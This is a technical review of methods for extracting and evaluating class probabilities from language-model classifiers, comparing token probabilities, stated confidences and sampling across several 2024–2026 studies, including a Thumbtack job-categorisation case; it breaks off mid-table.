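A classifier trained on labelled messages about repairs has learned how often each kind of repair comes up. A prompted model has only the instruction, the class names and its general knowledge of language. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, and researchers have to convert these into probabilities for the classes plumbing, electrical work and carpentry.

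### Three ways to get class probabilities

The most direct way is to read the token probabilities. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, append each class name to the prompt in turn and look up how probable the model finds it. If the name of class $c$ consists of the tokens $a_{c1}, a_{c2}, \dots$, then

$$P(a_c) = \prod_m P(a_{cm} \mid \text{prompt},\, a_{c1},\dots,a_{c,m-1}), \qquad f_c = \frac{P(a_c)}{\sum_j P(a_j)}.$$

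Here is an example for the home-repair website:

| Class name | First token | Second token | Product | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.675 |
| Electrical work | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| Carpentry | 0.04 | – | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The products add up to only 0.40 because the other 0.60 belongs to replies that aren't class names, such as "This sounds like a leak". Dividing each product by 0.40 gives a complete probability vector, including the lower-ranked classes.

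However, the vector depends on how the website words its classes. After "Electrical", half the probability went to continuations other than "work", such as "repairs". If the class were called "Electrical", its product would be 0.18 and the vector would be about (0.55, 0.37, 0.08) for the same message and model. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

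A stated confidence works with any model that can write a number. But if the model answers "plumbing, 60%", the other 40% could belong to electrical work, carpentry or a mix of the two. The answer doesn't give enough information to compute a multiclass Brier score or to decide whether an electrician should go. One can ask for a number for every class, but with dozens of classes the model has to write a long list of numbers that add up to 100%.

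The third way is to sample several answers and count them, which gives a coarse estimate of the whole probability vector. Suppose a model's answers follow the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and these are exactly the true class frequencies. In four samples, the third class is missing about two times in three, and its estimated probability is then zero. The most common answer makes up 68% of the samples on average but is right only 51% of the time (breaking ties at random), because an answer often wins the count by luck. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks overconfident by 17 percentage points.

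The sampling noise also raises the expected multiclass Brier score by $(1-\sum_c f_c^2)/m$ for $m$ samples. With four samples, the score rises from 0.54 to 0.675, slightly worse than the uniform forecast's 0.667. With 50 samples, the increase is about 0.01, but the model must be run 50 times.

### Better than guessing, worse than the base rate

Estienne and colleagues tested the token-probability method on two instruction-tuned models from September 2024, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The models classified film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia), online forum posts (20 Newsgroups) and customers' questions to a bank (Banking77), with 400 to 1,000 test examples per dataset.

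The table compares each unadapted model with a simple alternative that ignores the text. For errors, the alternative always guesses the most common class. For cross-entropy (the average logarithmic score) and the Brier score, the alternative is the base-rate forecast. A value of 1 means the model does no better than the alternative, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Classes | Llama, errors | Llama, cross-entropy | Llama, Brier | Qwen, errors | Qwen, cross-entropy |
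|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | – | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.60 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 0.58 | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 2.22 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.82 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 0.88 | 2.24 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 3.62 |

(Estienne and colleagues plot Llama's Brier score for SST-2 without printing the number.)

Llama's top predictions were more accurate than guessing on every dataset, but its cross-entropy was worse than the base rate's on every dataset except SST-2. The larger Qwen model did much better on the two tasks with the fewest classes and worse on the other three.

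By Brier score, Llama beat the base-rate forecast on three of the four datasets with a printed value, all but Banking77. Cross-entropy gives a different result because it has no upper limit, while the Brier score for one input cannot exceed 2. For example, a classifier might face 14 equally common classes, always give its top prediction a probability of 0.99, be right on 60% of inputs, and give the true class a probability of one in a million on the rest. Its Brier score would be about 0.85 times that of the base-rate forecast, but its cross-entropy would be about 2.1 times as high. Estienne and colleagues prefer cross-entropy because they have in mind high-stakes uses, where treating the true class as practically impossible could be disastrous. The Brier score is probably the better guide for someone choosing between an employee's check and an automatic decision when the costs are moderate.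 By that measure, Llama's raw probabilities were poor but usually had some value.

Llama's ECE on DBPedia was only 0.13, which would not have alerted anyone to a cross-entropy twice that of the base-rate forecast.

### What labelled examples can repair

Estienne and colleagues then adapted the models with small sets of labelled examples. Temperature scaling alone helped much less than a correction that also adds a bias for each class. They infer that much of the miscalibration came from wrong class frequencies, which biases can correct but a temperature cannot.

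A bias can also compensate for an awkward class name. In the example above, "Electrical work" had half the probability of "Electrical". If the probability is halved in this way on every message, doubling it before normalising corrects the error exactly.

They also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The table gives Llama's cross-entropy relative to the base-rate forecast, first with the smallest and then with the largest set of examples. Each figure is a median over several random choices of examples.

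| Dataset | Examples | Unadapted | Scale and biases | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32 / 512 | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| AG News | 32 / 512 | 1.49 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| DBPedia | 56 / 896 | 2.01 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 80 / 1,280 | 1.09 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.34 |
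| Banking77 | 154 / 2,464 | 2.24 | 0.60 / 0.48 | 1.05 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.11 |

Fine-tuning usually improved the top predictions much more than biases did, but it left the model overconfident. On Banking77, fine-tuning on 154 examples, two per class, roughly halved the errors, but the cross-entropy stayed just above that of predicting the base rate. Scaling with a single temperature then cut the cross-entropy from 1.05 to 0.50. Adding biases brought no further gain, presumably because the model had already learned the class frequencies during fine-tuning.

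Holding out examples to fit the temperature is costly when there are so few. Estienne and colleagues get around this as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on 70% of the examples.
2. Fit the temperature on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune a new model on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the new model.

This assumes that both models are overconfident to about the same degree, and the results suggest that the assumption is good enough.

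After this treatment and with the largest sets of examples, the small Llama model came close to the larger Qwen model on every dataset except SST-2. But adaptation can also make probabilities worse. Qwen's probabilities for SST-2 were already good, and with only 32 examples, all four adaptation methods in the results table raised the relative cross-entropy from 0.32 to between 0.43 and 0.53. The gains also depend on using the same prompt and the same kind of text afterwards.

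### Only eight different confidences

People who don't have access to a language model's token probabilities often prompt it for a confidence score instead. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B, a model from April 2025, to classify the 872 film reviews in the SST-2 test set and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. The model used only eight different scores, from 60 to 98, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95.

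Because the confidence scores take so few values, there are few possible thresholds. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of predictions left an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% required moving to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits as well as the digits themselves. Suppose the model writes "95". It may have given the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The new confidence is the expected value,

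$$10\,(0.7\times 9 + 0.3\times 8) + (0.8\times 5 + 0.2\times 0) = 87 + 4 = 91.$$

This treats the two digits as independent. The second digit's probabilities should depend on the first digit, but a service normally returns them only for the first digit the model wrote. The error should be small because the result depends mostly on the tens digit.

The method produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct confidence values per dataset, and reaching 98% accuracy on SST-2 now required rejecting only 28.1% of predictions. It takes no more computation than asking for the confidence in the usual way. However, it needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with services that don't provide them, which are the reason people rely on stated confidence. It also reduced the calibration error only from 0.235 to 0.234.

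### How random numbers got a lower calibration error

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence on four datasets with 2 to 10 classes. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and used random numbers as a baseline. The separation columns show the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means no separation.

| Source of confidence | Qwen3, ECE | Qwen3, separation | Claude, ECE | Claude, separation |
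|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.223 | 0.48 | 0.225 | 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 0.235 | 0.66 | 0.184 | 0.69 |
| Stated, for the best two guesses | 0.202 | 0.69 | 0.131 | 0.71 |
| Share of four samples | 0.296 | 0.57 | 0.266 | 0.58 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.283 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Stated, weighted by digit | 0.234 | 0.67 | – | – |

For Qwen3, random numbers had a lower ECE than stated confidence or token probabilities. This can happen, for example, if a model states 98% confidence for half of its answers and is right on 85% of them, and states 90% for the other half and is right on 55%. Its overall accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0.24. Random numbers between 0.5 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.13, because they are closer on average to the model's 70% accuracy.

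But the stated confidences are much more useful than the random numbers, and ECE does not measure this difference. Rejecting the half of the answers with the lower stated confidences raises accuracy on the rest from 70% to 85%, whereas rejecting the half with the lower random numbers leaves it at 70%. Recalibration can also map 98% to 85% and 90% to 55%, which removes the calibration error and still separates the more accurate answers from the less accurate ones. Recalibrating the random numbers can only replace them all with 70%.

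The ECE of 0.223 is puzzling because Merdjanovska and colleagues describe the random numbers as uniform between 0 and 1. If accuracy is $a$ at every confidence, such numbers have an ECE of $(a^2+(1-a)^2)/2$, which is at least 0.25. Computing ECE with the usual number of bins would hardly change this minimum. Perhaps the numbers came from a narrower range. The argument against relying on ECE alone doesn't depend on the exact figure, as the invented example shows.

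Counting four sampled answers had the highest ECE for both models, though some of that must be due to sampling noise. It also ranked last for both models in accuracy after rejecting uncertain predictions when the researchers used only thresholds that actually exist. It ranked first when they interpolated linearly between thresholds, as many earlier studies had done.

### Calibration before and after post-training

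Most of the models discussed so far had gone through post-training, which turns a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) into an assistant. Base models are often much better calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, studies this for questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" should count as one class. The researchers sample many replies to a question, use another language model to reduce each to a short answer, and take the share of replies with the most common answer as the model's confidence.

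The experiments used models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering the probability of its top answer to 60% on those questions would reduce the average logarithmic loss by about 0.023. Training should produce such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate before its first word how likely it is to end up with each answer. It often can for short answers. When it has to reason first, it may be unable to predict these probabilities, so the improvement is no longer easy to make. Nakkiran and colleagues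 prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that training makes the easy ones, which is plausible and supported by partial proofs and their experiments.

Post-training changes the model's training objective. In preference tuning, the model is trained on pairs of replies, one of which people preferred. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace overconfidence to a known side effect of this tuning. If 70% of people prefer one reply, the tuned model tends to give it more than 70% of the probability. This tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one letter.

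The experiments used four preference-tuned models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models were tested and then fine-tuned further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table gives the range across the four models in percentage points.

| Measure | Preference-tuned | Temperature scaling | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, similar questions | 14.2–20.1 | 6.0–11.3 | 2.4–6.5 |
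| ECE, a new dataset | 8.5–13.3 | 2.2–11.6 | 2.3–6.9 |
| Classwise error, similar questions | 8.7–9.8 | 3.4–4.9 | 5.8–8.0 |
| Classwise error, a new dataset | 5.6–13.3 | 4.8–12.0 | 3.8–6.4 |

Fine-tuning reduced the ECE on similar questions more than temperature scaling did, and it slightly improved accuracy. But on the same questions, temperature scaling had the lower classwise error for all four models, so the better method depends on whether one needs only the top probability. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models and left out the official Llama 3.1 model partly because its calibration was decent. The "before" figures therefore don't show what is typical of preference-tuned models.

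### Certain of the answer once the reasoning is done

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers is another common kind of post-training. Yaldiz and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning in January 2026, using three Qwen3 models from 2025 and 500 training examples per task. They took the probability of the final answer token as the confidence. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, in percent:

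| Model | Measure | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy | 67.5 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | ECE | 29.9 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | Accuracy | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | ECE | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |

The models were already extremely overconfident before reinforcement learning, and the training did not correct this. Nearly all their confidences were close to 1, so the ECE was not much less than the error rate, and it fell only because accuracy rose.

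The researchers found out why by examining the reasoning that comes before the answer. They sampled 64 responses to each question, and in 95% to almost 100% of them the answer token had a probability above 0.99. Then they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases, and its confidence stayed close to 1. The final token therefore repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability reflects only how clear that conclusion was.

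To get a class probability from such a model, one has to average over the different lines of reasoning $r$ that it might have followed:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, r).$$

If 70 out of 100 lines of reasoning about the dripping light end in "plumbing", each with near certainty, the average probability of "plumbing" is about 0.7, but its token probability after any one of those 70 is 0.99. Averaging brings back the extra computation of sampling. It also doesn't guarantee calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues' results for step-by-step reasoning show.

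The supervised models learned to answer directly, while those trained with reinforcement learning reasoned first, so some of the difference in ECE may come from the reasoning itself. Yaldiz and colleagues keep the reasoning and add a second loss for the answer token. When the answer is wrong, this loss pulls the probabilities towards equal values for all options. Their method reduced ECE by up to 9 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, with similar accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE in most cases on the training tasks.

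A model can also be rewarded for stating its confidence accurately. One such method gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score. Wang, Luo and colleagues found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) that this method lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B but did not help it separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

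Wang, Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning calibrates stated confidence poorly when the model rarely states low confidence before training. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on a question and can state a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.2. If it states 0.2 only once in 100 attempts, the push towards 0.2 is about 25 times weaker than if it did so half the time. The researchers therefore first fine-tune the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidences. This improved both calibration and separation across 16 benchmarks and five kinds of reinforcement learning.

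### When researchers use the confidence to select data

Social scientists now use language models to score texts on qualities such as politeness. Wang, Deng and Yang tested eight models on 14 such qualities in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (May 2026). The models gave scores from 0 to 100, and a score counted as right if it was close enough to the human one, for example within 10 points. This is a test of confidence in a single answer rather than of a probability vector.

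Calibration was poor for every method, but the degree varied. Stated confidence had an average ECE between 0.34 and 0.54. For four open models, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the score's tokens was better calibrated, with ECEs from 0.18 to 0.23. Asking the same models whether their own score was true, and using the probability of "True" as the confidence, gave ECEs from 0.36 to 0.69. GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, agreed best with human rankings, but its stated confidence was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.47.

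A case study shows how this can distort research. It estimated how strongly changes in consumer prices are associated with the US central bank's stance, as expressed in about 4,000 sentences from its meeting minutes. The estimated slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with labels from GPT-5-nano. Keeping only the sentences with a confidence above 90 reduced the GPT-5-nano slope to 0.026. A researcher would apply such a filter to get cleaner data, but here it moved the estimate further from the one based on human labels.

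Wang, Deng and Yang also tried post-hoc recalibration. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the confidence, brought the ECE down from as much as 0.69 to 0.04 or less in the cases they tabulate for two open models. They prefer temperature scaling because it keeps the confidences spread out, whereas Platt scaling squeezes them into a narrow range near the overall accuracy. However, Platt scaling did better in their own results. For one of the models, with token probabilities as the confidence, the Brier score was 0.231 before recalibration, 0.220 after temperature scaling and 0.170 after Platt scaling. If confidences barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, they should fall in a narrow range, and spreading them out would not add information.

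### Frontier models in the second half of 2026

Tests of the newest commercial models mostly ask for a stated confidence in one answer, so they don't measure calibration for the lower-ranked classes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some questions required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a book, or for something only a person who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

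The Brier scores here compare the stated confidence in an answer with whether the answer was right, on the halved scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from February 2026, each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 0.141 with little reasoning and about 0.12 with more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2026, scored 0.367, so its confidences, taken at face value, were worse than always stating 50%, which scores 0.25.

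ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the models did worse than a random guesser who always states 25%, which scores 0.1875. That comparison is less damning than it sounds. The guesser scores well because it is nearly always safe to bet against a random guess. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and far more accurate, but it scores 0.25. A fairer reference for each model is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its own accuracy.

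*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit, had AI agents answer questions and rate their confidence. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5. If the model were well calibrated, about two of those answers would have been wrong, but 21 were. When the relevant evidence was buried, it made 22 mistakes in 118 such answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also from 2026, was close to calibrated in the first condition and mildly overconfident in the second. The two models answered the same kind of question in the same month, so overconfidence isn't inevitable in frontier models.

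In November, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol on open conjectures in geometric analysis (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model picked 100 that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, it attempted the remaining 87. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. That is respectable, given that all the forecasts had to lie between 50% and 100%, but it measures only how well the forecasts ranked the conjectures. Because every forecast was at least 50%, the model would also have had to settle at least about 44 of the 87 to be calibrated.

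## Prompted models and embedding-based classifiers on the same task

Comparing a trained classifier with a prompted model requires forecasts from both for the same inputs, classes and outcomes. A Thumbtack study by Kokkodis and colleagues has these for 95 categories of work. The researchers split 45,122 descriptions of household jobs by date, trained an embedding-based classifier on the earliest 37,634, and tested both it and GPT-4o mini on the remaining 7,488. Splitting by date makes the test harder but more realistic, because a deployed classifier always works on requests that come after its training data.

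| Measure | Embedding-based classifier | GPT-4o mini | Always the commonest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all requests | 44.1% | 29.5% | 28.2% |
| Accuracy, text only (4,630) | 37.3% | 22.8% | – |
| Accuracy, images only (451) | 41.2% | 33.1% | – |
| Accuracy, text and images (2,407) | 56.2% | 41.0% | – |
| Multiclass Brier score | 0.78 | 0.93 | – |

GPT-4o mini was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common category, and the larger GPT-4o did no better. Both models date from 2024, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well models from late 2026 would do.

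Both Brier scores are high (lower is better), but with 95 classes they need to be compared with reference forecasts. The uniform forecast scores 0.989. The base-rate forecast scores at most $1-0.282^2 \approx 0.920$, because the most common category makes up 28.2% of the requests. (The exact maximum is 0.915, reached if the other 94 categories are equally common.) The embedding-based classifier clearly did better than the base-rate forecast, but GPT-4o mini's scores, converted to probabilities, did not.

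The base-rate forecast uses frequencies from the test period, as in Brier's example, so it scores slightly better than it would with frequencies from the training period. The gap of 0.15 between the two systems is too large to be due to chance, because its standard error with 7,488 requests is at most about 0.02.

The classifier was trained on tens of thousands of Thumbtack's own labels, while GPT-4o mini was given neither labels nor the information that one category made up more than a quarter of the requests. The true class was the category of the professional the customer chose, so general knowledge of home repair may not be enough to predict it. For example, a model could have that knowledge but no information about whether Thumbtack's customers usually hire a handyman to mount a television. The comparison was sensible for Thumbtack, which already had the labels, but it doesn't show how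 the two methods would compare if both used the same labels.

### Scores that the prompt fixes in advance

The prompted Brier score has a more serious problem. A reply that follows the prompt exactly must give its ten categories the scores 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. After division by their total of 55, the category in place $r$ of the list always gets the probability

$$f_r = \frac{11-r}{55},$$

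and the other 85 categories get zero, whatever the customer wrote.

The squares of these ten probabilities add up to 385/3025, or about 0.127. If the true category has a score of $s$ (with $s=0$ if it isn't on the list), the request's contribution to the Brier score is

$$1.127-\frac{2s}{55}.$$

| Place of the true category | Score | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.182 | 0.764 |
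| Second | 9 | 0.164 | 0.800 |
| Fifth | 6 | 0.109 | 0.909 |
| Tenth | 1 | 0.018 | 1.091 |
| Not on the list | 0 | 0 | 1.127 |

A prompted model that put the right category first every time would score 0.764, less than 0.02 better than the embedding-based classifier, which scored 0.78 with an accuracy of 44.1%.

This calculation is based on the wording of the printed prompt and assumes that GPT-4o mini followed it. The required output format did not enforce the range or order of the scores, so some replies may have had ties or gaps. But the published results are consistent with the model mostly following the prompt. With an accuracy of 29.5%, the fixed scores would give a Brier score between 0.79 and 1.02, depending on where the true category ranked when it wasn't first, and the reported score of 0.93 is inside that range. Kokkodis and colleagues also tried dividing the top score by 10 instead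 of by the total. On their diagram, dividing by the total put all the points close together on the left, and dividing by 10 put them close together on the right. Fixed scores would produce the same pattern, with confidences of 0.18 and 1 respectively.

The paper concludes that the prompted scores vary too little to serve as a signal of confidence. That is true of these scores, but the instruction alone is enough to produce the lack of variation, since a person following it would also have given every first choice a 10. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4o mini could tell easy requests from hard ones. It also doesn't support the paper's expectation that adding examples or company data to the prompt would leave the calibration problem unsolved.

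In an earlier version of the prompt, the researchers asked for probabilities. They switched to whole numbers because the model performed significantly worse with decimals, but they did not publish Brier scores for the earlier version.

How much of the gap would remain without this handicap? The published figures set a limit for one simple correction, which replaces the fixed probability of each place with the share of requests for which that place was right. The first place would get 0.295. To find a limit for the second, note that a Brier score of 0.93 requires the true category to have had an average probability of

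$$\frac{1.127-0.93}{2}\approx 0.099.$$

Correct first choices supply $0.295 \times 0.182 \approx 0.054$ of this. The remaining 0.045 comes from the lower places. Each correct second choice adds 0.164, so the second choice can have been right on at most about 27% of requests, or 29% if we allow for rounding in the 0.93. The corrected forecast scores roughly one minus the sum of the squared shares. Assuming that lower places were not right more often than higher ones, it can't do better than

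$$1-0.295^2-0.29^2 \approx 0.83.$$

So the embedding-based classifier would still outperform the prompted model after the most favourable correction of this kind, mainly because its predictions are better. The accuracy results, which don't depend on the scores, support this. A correction that also used the class frequencies, or a prompt that allowed uncertain answers, might narrow the gap further.

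### A diagram with credit for related categories

Kokkodis and colleagues also drew a kind of reliability diagram for the top prediction. They describe the embedding-based classifier as relatively well calibrated, with points on both sides of the diagonal. But the vertical axis shows what they call relative accuracy, which gives partial credit when the predicted category is related to the true one.

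The amount of credit depends on the professionals. For a true category $y$ and a top prediction $\hat c$, it is

$$\text{Rel}(y,\hat c) = \text{share of professionals offering } y \text{ who also offer } \hat c.$$

For example, 80% of people who assemble furniture also install appliances. If a customer wants furniture assembled and the classifier predicts appliance installation, the prediction scores 0.8 instead of 0. This is a reasonable measure for a marketplace, since a customer in the slightly wrong category may still find someone who can do the job. It raises the classifier's score from 44.1% to 53.1% and GPT-4o mini's from 29.5% to 42.6%. Always guessing the most common category scores 42.0%.

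The horizontal axis shows the probability of the exact category, though, so the two axes describe different events. If the points scatter evenly around the diagonal, the average confidence must be close to the average relative accuracy of 53.1%. But the classifier got the exact category right only 44.1% of the time. It was therefore overconfident about the exact category by about nine percentage points, and its ordinary ECE was at least about 0.09.

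A classifier with calibrated probabilities for the categories would actually lie above the diagonal in this diagram. Its expected relative accuracy on a request is

$$\sum_c f_c\,\text{Rel}(c,\hat c).$$

If a model gives appliance installation a probability of 0.5, furniture assembly 0.4 and an unrelated category 0.1, the expected relative accuracy of predicting appliance installation is $0.5 + 0.4\times 0.8 = 0.82$, far above the confidence of 0.5. Plotting this sum on the horizontal axis would have tested the probabilities against the event the researchers cared about.

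The Brier score gives a second sign of miscalibration. If a classifier's whole vectors are calibrated, its expected score is one minus the average of $\sum_c f_c^2$. For a score of 0.78, this average must be 0.22. The squared confidence is one term of the sum, so its average is at most 0.22. Calibration also requires the mean confidence to equal the accuracy of 0.441, so the variance of the confidence is at most $0.22-0.441^2 \approx 0.026$ and its standard deviation at most about 0.16. But Kokkodis and colleagues describe the confidences as spread almost uniformly between 0 and 1, which would give a standard deviation of 0.29, more than calibration allows.

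Overconfidence is unsurprising because most categories appear only about 200 times in the data, which gave the classifier few examples for learning each category's weights, and because the test requests came from a later period. Temperature scaling on held-out requests might have removed much of the overconfidence, but the paper reports no recalibration of either system.

The confidences can still help a system decide when to ask a customer for more detail, because they varied widely and relative accuracy rose with them. But a confidence of 0.8 probably means a less than 80% chance that the exact category is correct.

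### From the experiment to live customers

Thumbtack later deployed a variation of the embedding-based classifier that chains several classifiers in a hierarchy and covers all the company's categories instead of 95. A customer types a description or adds photographs, and the system suggests a category, such as landscaper. The customer can confirm the suggestion or provide more information. If the predicted probability is below a threshold, the system asks the customer for more information.

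This version reached a relative accuracy of 89% in tests on past data and around 88% in an A/B test, which compares groups of live customers with and without a feature. The small difference suggests that the tests on past data predicted live performance well. Kokkodis and colleagues credit the changes in the system for the rise from 53.1% to 89%, but they don't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the larger set of categories.

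The live test provides much less evidence about calibration. Kokkodis and colleagues write in the introduction that the test also showed calibrated probabilities, but they publish no Brier score, ECE or reliability diagram for the deployed system. They don't give the threshold, the share of customers who fell below it, or the accuracy on either side of it. A classifier could reach the overall relative accuracy of 88% with either good or useless confidences. It would have helped a lot to know the average confidence of the predictions above the threshold and the share of them that were right.

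In a live test, the predictions shown to customers can also influence which category is recorded. A customer who sees "landscaper" may confirm it because it is close enough, even though they would have picked another category from a full list. If the recorded category depends on such confirmations, measured accuracy will be somewhat too high. Thumbtack did not deploy a prompted model, so the live results don't show how customers would have fared with one.

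### Probabilities from only one side

Kokkodis and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of trained classifiers and prompting, both focused on accuracy, that reached opposite conclusions. In one, a random forest on embeddings beat prompting by 22% at sorting educational questions. In the other, prompts with a few examples beat supervised classifiers at classifying products.

The May 2026 version of *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, a study of patents, measures calibration only for its embedding method. This method trains a small classification layer on the vector that a language model computes at the last token of a text, along with a small number of weights added to the model. The alternative, instruction tuning, trains the language model to write the name of the class. On the five-class task, the best embedding classifier had an F1 score (here equal to the share of correct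 answers) of 0.860, against 0.853 for the best instruction-tuned model in the main comparison, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports calibration figures for only one embedding classifier, based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which had an ECE of 0.094 and a Brier score of 0.232. The paper says that confidence thresholds would work for this classifier without correction, whereas the instruction-tuned model would need recalibration even when its accuracy is competitive. It gives no ECE or Brier score for the instruction-tuned model to support the claim about recalibration. One could have computed these scores from the probabilities of the class names, as Estienne and colleagues did.

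The same study prompted commercial models without training them. With five examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.823 and GPT-5 reached 0.807, four to five points below the best embedding classifier. This gap was much smaller than GPT-4o mini's at Thumbtack, but the task had only 5 classes and the models were newer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores. The instruction-tuned Mistral model had an F1 of 0.753 when it answered with letters and 0.850 when it answered with a structured list. A fixed answer format can therefore hurt a language model's accuracy as well as its calibration.

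*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) found that prompted models usually performed almost as well as conventionally trained classifiers on biomedical articles, especially when the prompt included a few examples. Token probabilities also gave more reliable class probabilities than asking the model for a numerical score. This is consistent with the suspicion that Thumbtack's way of extracting scores disadvantaged the prompted model.

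*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (Buckmann and Hill, 2024) compares GPT-4 with logistic regression on the embeddings of a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B, using 17 sentence classification tasks with two to four classes. GPT-4 averaged 77% accuracy without examples. Logistic regression reached 69% with 10 training examples, 80% with 100 and 83% with 400. In most tasks, it overtook GPT-4 with 60 to 75 examples per class.

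The study mainly measures accuracy, and its classifiers' probabilities would need careful checking before anyone acted on them. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, far more than there are training examples, and Buckmann and Hill chose the weakest penalty in the range their software tries. Many features and a weak penalty both make overconfidence more likely, even though the penalty hardly affected accuracy.

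### Brier scores for both sides on ten datasets

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026) compares prompted models with embedding-based classifiers and reports multiclass Brier scores for both. The task was to decide whether a social media post expresses joy, sadness, anger or fear. The ten datasets cover five languages and contain 12,633 test posts in total.

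The trained classifiers were encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and output a vector for it. The researchers fine-tuned them on labelled posts, so these vectors changed during training, unlike the fixed embeddings at Thumbtack. The other systems were not trained on these datasets. Three were decision models, a type of product that first appeared in the autumn of 2026. A decision model takes a question and a closed list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers also read the probabilities of the four class names from two ordinary prompted models, Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

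The table gives averages over the ten datasets. The recalibrated columns show the results after temperature scaling.

| System | ECE | Brier | ECE, recalibrated | Brier, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 0.098 | 0.286 | 0.047 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions (decision model) | 0.090 | 0.280 | 0.041 | 0.265 |
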